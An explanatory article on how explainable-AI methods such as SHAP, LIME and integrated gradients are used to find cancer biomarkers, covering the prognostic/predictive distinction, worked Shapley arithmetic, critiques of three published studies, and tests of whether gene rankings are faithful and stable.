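# Explainable AI for cancer biomarker discovery: what counts as a usable explanation for clinicians

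## Cancer biomarkers and the three claims an explanation can support

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for showing which inputs a model relied on to make a prediction. Cancer researchers use it to find biomarkers. They train a model on data from many tumours to predict an outcome such as survival or response to a drug, then apply an XAI method to identify which genes, mutations or areas of tissue the model relied on. Those inputs become candidate biomarkers. Whether a doctor can use a candidate depends on distinctions that oncologists drew long before researchers trained neural networks on tumour data.

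### Diagnostic, prognostic and predictive biomarkers

*The BEST Resource* (2016), a glossary shared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes a biomarker roughly as a defined characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biological processes, disease, or the response to a treatment or other exposure. Examples include a mutation, a protein level in the blood, and a pattern on a scan. How a patient feels and how long the patient lives are outcomes rather than biomarkers, and a biomarker is useful only to the extent that it predicts them.

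A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease, or identifies people with one subtype of it, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Diagnostic Biomarker* (2016). A prognostic biomarker indicates the likely course of a disease regardless of treatment. AI already supplies some prognostic biomarkers. In October 2026 the FDA cleared a tool that uses MRI scans to estimate the risk of breast cancer recurrence, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA clears TumorSight Risk, an AI-powered, MRI-derived breast cancer recurrence risk assessment* (2026).

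A predictive biomarker indicates who will benefit from one treatment rather than another. A well-established example is microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. Tumours with a lot of it (MSI-high) are candidates for the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab. In November 2026, the FDA approved another laboratory test for finding patients with these tumours (OncLive, *FDA Approves Companion Diagnostic for Pembrolizumab in MSI-H Solid Tumors*, 2026).

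The term "predictive biomarker" can mislead readers from machine learning, where every model is "predictive" because it makes predictions. A model that forecasts survival very accurately may have found only prognostic biomarkers. To see the difference between prognostic and predictive biomarkers, suppose that two markers each split patients into positive and negative, and that doctors can choose between drug A and drug B.

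| | Response on drug A | Response on drug B | Gain from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker 1 positive | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Marker 1 negative | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Marker 2 positive | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Marker 2 negative | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

Marker 1 is prognostic. Patients who have it do twice as well whichever drug they take, so it gives a doctor no reason to prefer drug A. Marker 2 is predictive, because patients who have it gain 30 points from drug A and the others gain nothing. The difference in gain between patients with and without a marker is called the treatment-by-biomarker interaction. It is 30 points for marker 2 and zero for marker 1.

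Without the drug B column, the two markers look identical, at 60% against 30%. For this reason, a study of patients who all received the same therapy generally cannot tell the two kinds apart, as the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group warns in *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016). An AI model trained on records from a hospital where everyone got drug A has the same limitation. It would associate either marker with double the chance of response, and even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model would rank either marker first.

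A predictive marker can also look useless at first. The working group describes one where positive and negative patients survive equally long on the experimental drug, but positive patients do worse on standard treatment. The marker is predictive because the new drug removes that disadvantage, and it is prognostic as well. HER2, a growth-signal receptor that some breast cancers overproduce, is also both prognostic and predictive, according to OncLive's *Prognostic vs predictive factors in oncology carry differing intent*. It marked patients with a worse outlook, and it now guides the choice of drugs that target it.

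Evidence for a predictive biomarker has to come from a comparison. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of bladder cancer, sets a strict standard of a randomised trial with a comparison arm, the marker measured in both arms, and a formal test of the interaction between marker and treatment. Stored samples from an older randomised trial can also serve if the researchers fixed their analysis in advance and the result is then replicated. One exception is vemurafenib, a melanoma drug that blocks the protein made by a mutated BRAF gene. The early evidence that it would not work without the mutation was so strong that the definitive trials enrolled only patients who had it.

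A prognostic marker can help clinicians decide whether to treat a patient at all, but not whether to choose treatment A or B. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argues that for drugs without a specific molecular target, prognosis is often more important than treatment interaction. Suppose a chemotherapy cuts everyone's risk of recurrence by a quarter. A 40% risk drops to 30%, and an 8% risk drops to 6%. The relative benefit is the same, so there is no interaction, but the higher-risk patient has five times as much to gain and may reasonably accept side effects that the other would refuse.

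### From candidate to clinic

*Quantitative Mass Spectrometry-Based Proteomics for Biomarker Development in Ovarian Cancer* describes the steps for bringing a biomarker into use. In discovery, researchers measure many molecules in tissue or body fluids and keep those associated with the outcome of interest. In analytical validation, a laboratory checks that its test measures the molecule accurately and consistently. In clinical validation, researchers check that the result separates patients with the disease from those without it, or patients who fare well from those who fare badly. The last step is to show clinical utility, meaning that patients are better off because a doctor ordered the test and acted on the result.

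In *The failure of protein cancer biomarkers to reach the clinic*, Diamandis (2012) reviewed 30 years of published blood markers and found that very few, if any, new ones had entered clinical practice. Fraud explained a handful of the failures. The rest were either false discoveries or real ones that were not good enough to use.

Arithmetic explains much of why some markers are chance findings and others are real but inadequate. If a researcher tests 18,000 genes against survival at the usual 5% threshold and none has any real connection to it, about 900 will still pass by chance. A blood test based on a real marker might catch 90% of cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy people. If 100,000 people take it and 100 of them have the cancer, it will find 90 of those cancers but also raise 9,990 false alarms.

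*Prognostic and Predictive Molecular Biomarkers for Colorectal Cancer* lists other, more practical reasons: small patient groups, no agreed cut-off between positive and negative, technical differences between laboratories, and a shortage of well-designed validation studies, which often cost more than the team behind the original finding can afford.

AI biomarkers face the same steps, though how much evidence they need depends on how novel they are. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*, by Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, reports what a panel of 37 experts agreed for the European Society for Medical Oncology. Software that automates a pathologist's count, such as the share of cells that stain for HER2, needs a study of its agreement with at least two experts working independently. Software that infers a known marker from unusual data, such as MSI from an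 ordinary tissue slide, needs a comparison with the standard laboratory test. Good retrospective data may be enough for a new prognostic score, but a new predictive score also needs a prospective clinical trial if it is meant to forecast response to a new treatment.

Practice lags well behind. Aldea and colleagues note that more than 40% of AI devices with FDA approval in 2024 had no clinical validation data. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (Yadav and Gupta, 2026) graded seven representative studies of cancer AI by maturity. Six were at the level of retrospective validation at outside or multiple centres. The seventh, the only one at the top level, was a randomised trial of software that detects polyps during colonoscopy, and it measured polyps found rather than deaths avoided.

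### The data behind the models

Four types of data come up often. Mutation data list the changes in a tumour's DNA, and a model usually receives them as a long row of yes-or-no entries, one for each gene or variant. From these it might predict the tumour's subtype or its likely response to a drug. Most entries are "no", so the model has very few examples of rare mutations to learn from.

Gene expression is the amount of RNA that cells make from each gene, roughly a measure of how active the gene is. The data are continuous numbers for a great many genes. Ciaperoni, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction*, started from about 18,000 genes in cancer cell lines, which are tumour cells kept growing in laboratory dishes. For each drug, they sorted the cell lines into thirds (sensitive, intermediate and resistant), used an algorithm to discard genes that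 carried no signal, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict each cell line's third.

Researchers also combine several molecular layers, typically DNA, RNA and proteins, in an approach called multi-omics. A model can merge the layers at the start or make a prediction from each and combine the predictions at the end. Nativel, Dandou and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, cite a study of operable gastric cancer in which adding layers improved predictions of patient outcomes. They also list weaknesses of the public databases that most such models learn from, including The Cancer Genome Atlas. One is that the records of each patient's treatment are often incomplete, and those records are needed to fill in both drug columns of the table above.

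The last sort is the tissue slide, a thin slice of tumour stained to show its structures under a microscope. A scan of one slide can contain billions of pixels, so software cuts the image into small tiles, turns each tile into a list of numbers, and pools the lists into a single prediction for the patient. Some of these predictions concern things no pathologist could reliably see, such as whether a particular gene carries a mutation.

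### What one sentence about one gene can support

An explanation might yield a sentence like *High BCL2 expression moved the prediction for this leukaemia towards response to venetoclax.* The BCL2 gene's protein helps cells survive, and the drug venetoclax blocks that protein.

Taken strictly, this is a model claim, a statement about which inputs produced a model's output. A data scientist can test it without laboratory work by lowering the BCL2 value in the data, rerunning the model and checking whether the prediction changes.

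Since the drug blocks the BCL2 protein, most readers will take the sentence to mean that these cells depend on BCL2 and will die without it. That is a biological claim, a statement about what is happening in the tumour, and the explanation does not establish it. The expression levels of many genes rise and fall together, so BCL2 may be a proxy for another gene that the cells depend on. Or the training data may have mixed blood cancers with solid tumours, and the model may have used BCL2 mostly to recognise the blood cancers. Supporting the biological claim requires a lab experiment that switches the gene off in the cells and tests whether they die.

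The treatment claim is that a finding should change what the patient receives, in this case that the patient should get venetoclax because BCL2 is high. Even solid biology does not settle that, because patients with high BCL2 might do just as well on the alternative drug, which would make BCL2 another marker 1. The claim needs results from patients with high and low BCL2 on both treatments, and so do models that estimate the benefit of one drug over another.

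Some of the field's terms blur these distinctions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) use "causal validity" for the finding that changing a highlighted region changes the model's prediction. This describes a cause only within the model. They distinguish it from whether the explanation fits what pathologists know about tissue, and note that a model can pass either test and fail the other. A reader who sees "causal" in an abstract may miss this distinction.

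The rules for classifying genetic variants already require similar caution. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that computational predictions of harm count only as supporting evidence, while strong functional evidence requires a validated laboratory experiment. Ciaperoni and colleagues likewise present the gene interactions their method finds as hypotheses for others to test.

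The treatment claim can also stand on its own. If a randomised trial shows that patients do better when a score guides their treatment, the score is useful even if nobody can say how it works. The European panel rated accuracy against a clear reference standard and performance across different settings as essential, but explainability only as recommended, mainly to check that the model isn't relying on an irrelevant shortcut. Innani and colleagues argue that explanations are not always necessary but do a lot to build trust, especially while a tool is new.

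### One patient or the whole model

The BCL2 sentence is a local explanation because it concerned a single leukaemia. A global explanation describes how much each input contributes across the entire dataset. Analysts often derive global explanations from local ones. For example, SHAP, an attribution method, divides each patient's prediction into scores for the inputs, and analysts average the size of each input's scores over all patients to produce the published ranking.

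Averaging a feature's effect over all patients can hide a large effect in a few. Suppose a mutation occurs in one patient in 200 and shifts that patient's predicted response by 40 points. Its average effect is 0.2 points, so it ranks far below a gene that shifts every patient's prediction by 3 points, even though the mutation matters more for the patient who has it.

People confuse local and global explanations. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* describes a test with a COVID-19 decision tool, in which explanations did not improve critical understanding of the model's differing recommendations for 57% of participants. This confusion was one suspected reason. The bar chart of important features changed order from patient to patient, as a local explanation should, but users may have expected a fixed list.

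The right scope for an explanation depends on who is using it. A data scientist wants to know whether the model works for the right reasons or has learned to recognise pen marks on the slides or the scanner at one hospital. That requires technical detail, usually a view of the whole model, and a close look at the cases it gets wrong. A cancer researcher choosing which of several hundred genes to spend a year studying in the laboratory would naturally start with a global ranking, provided it stays stable when the model is retrained.

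*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that health professionals cared most about local explanations, which show which features counted in a case, how certain the output was, and what similar cases looked like. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* adds that doctors also need to know where the data came from, how well the model performs and where it may be biased. A list of gene scores contains none of this information, yet developers tend to produce such lists. Explanations outside oncology have a similar problem. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reviewed research on AI that analyses patients' voices and found that every study had aimed its explanations at technical readers.

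## How SHAP and related methods score each gene's contribution

Developers who explain a cancer model usually show gene scores, most of which come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Its central idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP applies this idea with the model's prediction as the winnings and the genes as the players.

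### Dividing a prediction between two genes

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of recurrence from two genes, A and B. With neither gene known, the predicted risk is 0.20. With only A known it is 0.50, with only B it is 0.40, and with both it is 0.80. Together the two genes raise the predicted risk by 0.60, and the problem is how to divide that rise between them.

A gene's Shapley value is the average change in the model's prediction when that gene is added, taken over every possible order of adding the genes one at a time. The average is needed because the change depends on which genes were added before it.

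| Order | Change from adding A | Change from adding B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B first, then A | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.25, which sum to the 0.60 rise. For gene i in a model with d genes, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

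Here S is a set of genes that leaves out i, |S| is the number of genes in it, and v(S) is the prediction with only those genes known. The first bracket is the share of all gene orders in which exactly the genes in S come before i, and the second is the change in the prediction from adding i to S. The sum runs over every possible S. With two genes, both weights are one half. With three, the weights are 1/3 for adding gene i first, 1/6 for adding it after either one of the others, and 1/3 for adding it last.

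Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the four conditions that make this the only possible rule. The scores must sum to the total. Two interchangeable genes must get equal scores, and a gene that never changes the prediction must get zero. If two models' outputs are added together, each gene's score in the combined model must be the sum of its scores in the two models. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar result for explaining predictions, and these theorems give SHAP much of its reputation for rigour. But the theorems assume v is given and don't specify how to get a prediction out of a model when some of the genes are missing.

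The averaging also hides interactions between genes. Alone, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.20, so 0.10 of the rise appears only when both genes are known. SHAP gives half of that 0.10 to each gene, so their scores are 0.35 and 0.25.

### What stands in for a missing gene

Most models cannot run if a gene's value is missing. To get a prediction with only gene A known, the software fills in gene B with values from a set of reference patients (the background set), runs the model on each version and averages the results. Doing this for every gene at once gives the baseline, which is 0.20 in the example. Each SHAP score measures part of the difference between that baseline and the patient's prediction.

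The choice of reference patients changes what a score means. Against a background of healthy volunteers, a gene's score helps explain why the model classifies this person as a cancer patient. Against people with the same cancer, it helps explain why this patient's predicted risk differs from theirs. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. With a reference of 0 and 0, the correct split is half the credit each, because neither input has any effect without the other. With a reference of 1 and 0, the correct split gives the second input all the credit, because the first hasn't changed.

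A second choice concerns genes that rise and fall together. Suppose half of patients have high levels of both gene A and gene B, and the other half have low levels of both. The model uses only A, and predicts 0.80 when A is high and 0.20 when A is low. The baseline is 0.50, so for a patient with high levels there is 0.30 to divide between the two genes.

The interventional version of SHAP fills in a missing gene with values from any reference patient. Knowing B then doesn't change the prediction, so A gets the full 0.30 and B gets zero. The conditional version uses only reference patients who resemble this one on the known genes. Everyone with high B also has high A, so knowing B alone lifts the prediction to 0.80, and each gene gets 0.15 even though the model does not use B.

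*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the purpose. The interventional version is true to the model, which suits someone checking what the software computes, while a biologist looking for genes that carry information about the disease may be better served by the conditional version, which is true to the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a test on gene expression in a blood cancer, in which the conditional version identified more of the true underlying variables.

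The interventional version runs the model on combinations of gene values that may not exist in any tumour, such as high A with low B, where nobody has checked the model's output. The conditional version needs an estimate of how each set of genes predicts the rest, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies as its main disadvantage. A published bar chart looks the same either way, so Sarpong and Commey want authors to state which version they used. Correlated genes also make rankings less stable when researchers retrain the model.

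### Getting round the arithmetic

The formula needs a prediction for every possible set of genes, and each extra gene doubles the number of sets. Ten genes have 1,024 sets and 20 have about a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 genes. The shortest gene list in the drug-response work by Ciaperoni and colleagues had 776 genes, so the number of possible sets has 234 digits.

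The software can estimate Shapley values by drawing random orders of the genes, adding the genes in each order, and averaging how much each one changes the prediction. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Lundberg and Lee proposed a more efficient variant, Kernel SHAP, which samples sets of genes instead. It runs the model on each set, then fits a linear equation with one coefficient per gene. Sets that contain almost no genes or almost all of them get the most weight because they best isolate the effect of a single gene. If the software included every set, the coefficients would equal the exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP works on any model, but it is slow.

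*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster way to compute exact Shapley scores for tree ensembles. A decision tree is a short series of tests, such as whether a gene's level exceeds a cut-off, and a gene that appears in none of them cannot affect the result. TreeSHAP works down the tree and tracks the proportion of all gene sets that would end at each leaf, so it doesn't have to run through the sets one by one. Its running time grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five, this product is 800,000. Shapley scores add across models, so a gene's score for the ensemble is the sum of its scores for the individual trees. Ciaperoni and colleagues chose a tree ensemble for their predictions partly because TreeSHAP is fast.

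If a model is linear and its genes are independent, a gene's score is its weight in the model multiplied by the difference between the patient's level and the average level.

### LIME, gradient times input and integrated gradients

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced a year before SHAP, explains a single prediction by approximating the model near that patient's data. The software makes many altered copies of the data, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear model, usually with only a few genes, and reports each gene's coefficient as its score. In the original experiments, non-experts used LIME explanations to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world.

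Kernel SHAP works much like LIME, and the important difference is how the two methods weight the random copies. LIME uses weights chosen by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee showed that those weights do not produce Shapley values. LIME scores therefore need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so readers lose an easy way to check them. The scores can also change with the random copies and the neighbourhood size the analyst chooses.

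For neural networks, gradient methods can score genes with less computation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every gene, meaning how fast the output changes as that gene's level changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this by the level itself: xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. This method can miss a gene's contribution when its effect levels off, a problem called saturation. If a gene raises the predicted risk by 0.60 as its level goes from 0 to 1 and has no further effect above 1, its gradient is zero for a patient at level 2. The gene therefore scores zero despite having added 0.60 to the risk.

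Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses this by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the patient x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, every gene moves in a straight line from its baseline level to the patient's level. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the software approximates it in a few dozen to a few hundred steps. In the saturation example, the gradient is 0.60 for the first half of the path and zero for the second half, so it averages 0.30. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct 0.60. As with SHAP, the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction.

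Integrated gradients moves all the genes together along one path from a baseline, whereas SHAP adds them in every order. It also needs a model with gradients, which rules out tree ensembles. For expression data, an all-zero baseline is much more sensible after standardisation, when zero means each gene's average level in the cohort, than in raw data, where it describes a cell in which no gene is expressed.

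We can apply all four methods to the two-gene example. Let a and b, one for each gene, be 0 at the gene's baseline level and 1 at the patient's level. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.20 + 0.30a + 0.20b + 0.10ab, which reproduces the four predictions from earlier.

| Method | Score for A | Score for B | Sum (the actual rise is 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
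| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The LIME row assumes that a copy loses three-quarters of its weight for each gene set back to baseline. A different weighting would give different scores. SHAP and integrated gradients agree here because the formula is so simple. If the risk were a²b, integrated gradients would give A two-thirds of the credit, but SHAP would give it half.

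SHAP and LIME can differ much more on real data. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used both methods to explain one patient's low predicted risk of heart disease. SHAP gave its largest downward score, −0.15, to the type of chest pain. LIME gave chest pain only −0.02, and gave its largest downward score, −0.13, to the absence of angina during exercise.

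### Reading a patient plot and a cohort ranking

A patient-level SHAP plot (often called a waterfall plot) starts at the baseline and adds one bar per gene until it reaches the patient's prediction. The direction of each bar shows whether the gene raises or lowers the prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a patient with a predicted risk of 15%, compared with an average of 10%. Age contributes +2 points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1, which add up to the 5-point difference. The +4 describes how the model reached 15%, and does not mean that lowering this patient's blood pressure would cut the real risk by four points.

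The units need checking before anything else. Some plots show probability, as in that example. Others show log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Gradient-boosted classifiers add up their trees on the log-odds scale, so their SHAP scores often appear in those units. A bar of +0.69 log-odds doubles the odds, and what that does to the probability depends on the starting point:

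| Probability before | Probability after +0.69 log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Even on the probability scale, the same result can be reported in two ways that sound different. The heart patient's scores summed to −0.19, a fall in risk from about 53% to about 34%. Padmanabhan and colleagues also describe this as a risk about 36% lower than average.

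A cohort-level ranking averages the sizes of a gene's SHAP scores and ignores their signs, so it shows how much the gene moves predictions but not in which direction. If three patients score +0.35, −0.30 and +0.25 for a gene, the gene ranks with a score of 0.30, whereas a plain average would give 0.10. A beeswarm plot also shows direction, with one dot per patient placed by SHAP score and coloured by the gene's expression level. If the high-expression dots sit on the right and the low-expression dots on the left, high expression raises the prediction. When both colours appear on both sides, the gene's effect probably depends on other genes.

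### What three biomarker studies support

Even a model that barely beats guessing can produce a neat ranking of genes, so it makes sense to check the model's performance before looking at its ranking. In an early example, *Explainable discovery of disease biomarkers*, Huang, Suominen and colleagues (2023) used blood measurements from 113 women with ovarian cancer and 894 without it. They kept the 20 most useful variables, trained three kinds of model on 80% of the women and tested them on the rest. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 71%, which means it would score a randomly chosen woman with cancer above a randomly chosen woman without it 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

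Seven of the 20 variables, including the five ranked highest, were versions of CA-125 and HE4, two proteins that doctors already use to assess ovarian masses. The versions were on different scales or came from different laboratory panels. SHAP divides credit among such near-copies, so the bar for any one of them understates how much the model relied on the protein.

The patient-level plots are easy to misread because they explain the probability of *not* having cancer. One woman with cancer had a 9.6% probability of being a "non-case", which was so low mainly because her CA-125 was high. In the cohort plot, high CA-125 went with negative scores for many women and positive scores for others, which the researchers found contradictory. If that plot also scored the "non-case" outcome, the negative scores are expected and only the positive ones need explaining.

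Huang and colleagues took the agreement with medical knowledge as convincing evidence that the method could be trusted, but it is better evidence that the explanation is plausible than that it is faithful. They also found no significant difference between the SHAP ranking and a ranking by p-value. However, their test checks whether one list is systematically higher than the other, so a null result does not show that the order is the same. The study supports the claim that this random forest relied mainly on CA-125 and HE4. The link between those proteins and ovarian cancer rests on earlier research, and Huang and colleagues note that Shapley analysis shows correlation rather than cause.

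In *Interpretable Multi-Cancer Early Detection*, Hajjar, Aldabbagh and Albaradei (2025) looked for new markers in platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Platelets take up RNA from tumours, so their RNA might reveal a cancer elsewhere in the body. The team analysed 2,018 public samples, 1,628 of them from people with one of 18 tumour types. They narrowed the genes to 300 at most, removed genes that closely tracked another on the list, and trained seven kinds of model. They chose the genes using a third of the full dataset, which may have included people on whom they later tested the models. If so, the results would look better than they should.

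The best model, a small neural network, had an AUC of 0.93. It detected 300 of the 327 cancers in the test set but wrongly flagged 25 of the 78 people without cancer (32%). The team had excluded 333 controls with inflammation or other illnesses that can alter platelet RNA. A screening programme would have to test people like that too, so its false-positive rate would probably be higher.

The team calculated SHAP scores for each model and combined them, giving more weight to models with a higher AUC. SLC38A2, which encodes a transporter for the nutrient glutamine, ranked near the top, along with USF3, DHCR7 and IFITM3. Agreement between the models' gene rankings varied. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the neural network and logistic regression scored 0.76, while two kinds of tree ensemble scored 0.56. All seven models correctly predicted cancer in one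 sample, but the genes that contributed most differed between models.

The team used the entire training set as the SHAP background for most models, and about four in five people in the study had cancer. If the training set kept that proportion, the scores mostly show how a person differs from other cancer patients, but screening depends on how they differ from healthy people. The team also set outlying SHAP scores to zero before ranking genes globally, which could remove a gene that matters a great deal to a few patients.

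Nine of the top 15 genes appeared again in a second dataset of 255 samples. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the team had trained new models on that dataset. If they reused the original models, some overlap was likely because those models would still have relied on the same genes. The evidence supports the claim that several kinds of model rely on these genes. It provides only a lead about the biology, since a listed gene may stand in for a correlated one that the team removed, and platelet RNA may reflect the body's reaction to illness as well as the tumour. The authors describe their less familiar candidates, USF3, CLINT1 and ZNF542, as hypothesis-generating.

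Both studies scored genes one at a time, so their scores can hide the effects of gene combinations, like the 0.10 in the two-gene example. Ciaperoni and colleagues designed ILLUME+ to show these combinations. For each drug, ILLUME+ trains an extra neural network that compresses a cell line's genes into 96 combined quantities, keeping cell lines close together when the drug-response model treats them alike. It then fits a simple model to those quantities and translates the result back into genes. It outputs gene scores, if-then rules, changes that would flip the prediction, and pairs of genes that appear in the same rule more often than expected by chance.

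One rule for erlotinib, a drug that blocks the growth-signal receptor EGFR, predicts resistance when six genes are each above or below a certain level. One condition is a raised level of PSEN2, a gene that helps switch on the Notch signalling pathway, which earlier laboratory work had linked to erlotinib resistance. The other five genes are less clearly connected to the drug.

The researchers compared ILLUME+ with SHAP and LIME on 20 drugs, with about 500 cell lines for most of them. ILLUME+ ranked the drugs' known targets higher than either method did, and its scores changed less between similar cell lines. Its top gene pairs shared biological pathways significantly more often than its bottom pairs for all 20 drugs, while the same was true of SHAP's interaction scores for 40% of the drugs. The researchers chose these 20 drugs from 151 because their filtering step had kept every known target,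 so it was possible to find them.

The weakest part of the ILLUME+ work is the model it explains. The model's accuracy, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.35 to 0.58 depending on the drug, while guessing among three equal groups would score about 0.33. The rules also come from a simplified imitation of the model. Agreement between the two ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, so the rules support claims about the model only to that extent.

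The results for venetoclax, the BCL2-blocking drug, show why the gene pairs are still only hypotheses about biology. In sensitive cell lines, the top pairs involved inflammation and immune cell movement, which the researchers took as a sign that exposure to the immune system makes a cancer more vulnerable. But cell lines grow in dishes, without an immune system. The genes may instead mark the cell lines that came from blood cancers, and so might a high BCL2 level.

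## Testing whether a gene ranking is faithful and stable

A gene ranking is faithful if it correctly describes what the model used, plausible if it agrees with what an expert already believes, and stable if it stays much the same when researchers retrain the model or resample the data. A ranking can have one of these properties and lack another, so a plausible ranking may not be faithful.

Suppose two hospitals supply tumour samples for a study of relapse. One treats sicker patients and also leaves its samples at room temperature for longer, so their RNA starts to break down. A model trained on these samples could predict relapse fairly well from genes whose measured levels drop as RNA decays. A faithful ranking would put those genes at the top, which would baffle an oncologist. A ranking headed by well-known genes that drive cell division would look far more plausible but would misrepresent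 the model. The faithful ranking is more useful because it exposes the model's reliance on how the samples were handled.

A gene ranking can be stable and plausible without being faithful to the model. If a researcher ignores the model and sorts genes by their average RNA level in each tumour type, retraining the model will not change the list. The list will often be plausible too. For example, the RNA for albumin, a protein made by the liver, is among the most abundant in liver tumours. But any match between this list and the genes the model used would be luck.

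Sample quality is a concern in real data. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026) describes a method for data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) that discards genes whose levels vary with sample quality within a cancer type before training any model.

### Removing genes and retraining models

The most direct test of faithfulness is to remove the top-ranked genes and see how much the prediction changes. The software replaces their values with a reference, such as the average across patients, and reruns the same model. The altered profile may not resemble any real tumour, a weakness that interventional SHAP also has.

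A large drop means little without a comparison. Removing random genes is too weak a test, because many genes are silent in any given tumour and replacing one silent value with another changes nothing. It is fairer to use random genes with expression levels similar to those of the genes being tested. *Panoramic modelling of single-cell transcriptomes at scale with CellNet* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model of gene activity in single cells. For each cell, the researchers removed the 32 inputs that had raised the prediction most, then compared the drop with the average drop from removing eight random sets matched for expression.

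Researchers can also apply the same attribution method to an untrained network with the same design but random weights. If it gives much the same gene ranking as the trained network, the ranking reflects the data or the network's design rather than anything the model learned. Researchers run similar checks on heatmaps of tissue slides and on P-NET, a network whose layers follow known biological pathways.

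Some teams instead train new models on the top-ranked genes alone. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compared explanation methods this way on breast cancer subtypes, using the top gene, then the top two, and so on up to 20. Methods that scored each gene in isolation did poorly, possibly because they neglect interactions. This test shows that the chosen genes carry information about the subtype, but not that the original model relied on them.

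A gene ranking can easily pass a perturbation test because gene expression data are so redundant. *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (2023) found that 50 to 100 genes were enough to classify TCGA tumours into 33 types. The study also simulated data in which the informative genes were known. In one simulation, both models tested classified at least 99.9% of samples correctly, and perturbing the top-ranked genes changed their predictions almost completely. Yet the rankings matched the truly informative genes only about 45% of the time. The models did not need every informative gene, so a ranking could accurately reflect what they used and still miss many informative genes.

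To test stability, researchers retrain the model with a new random seed, the number that fixes chance events in training such as the starting weights. They can then compare the two lists of top genes with the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two top-ten lists that share four genes contain 16 different genes in total, so their Jaccard index is 4/16, or 0.25. Describing the same lists as having "40% overlap" makes them seem more similar. The index ignores the order of genes within each list.

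The overlap expected by chance between two lists of top genes depends on how many genes are in the panel. *GESTALT* (2026), which describes a model that generates tissue images from gene expression, compared rankings of the most influential genes on different lung slides. The top 50 lists shared 43 genes, or 86%, whereas two unrelated lists from the 343-gene panel would have shared about 15%. In a breast cancer comparison with 280 genes, unrelated top 100 lists would have shared 36%, so an overlap of 40% there would be barely better than chance. The researchers used the same trained model on every slide, so the 86% shows that the model behaves consistently on new tissue, but a second model might rely on other genes.

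### What enrichment analysis adds

Enrichment analysis is a common way to argue that a gene list makes biological sense. Researchers compare the list with published gene sets, such as the members of a signalling pathway, and look for sets that overlap it more than would be expected by chance.

Suppose a model could choose from 18,000 genes, a pathway contains 180 of them, and four of the model's top 50 genes belong to that pathway. Chance alone would put half a gene there on average. The hypergeometric test, which counts the possible ways of drawing 50 genes, gives a probability of about 0.0016 for four or more. But CellNet's developers ran 10,720 such tests, and chance alone would produce about 17 results that extreme. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results, and required at least three overlapping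 genes.

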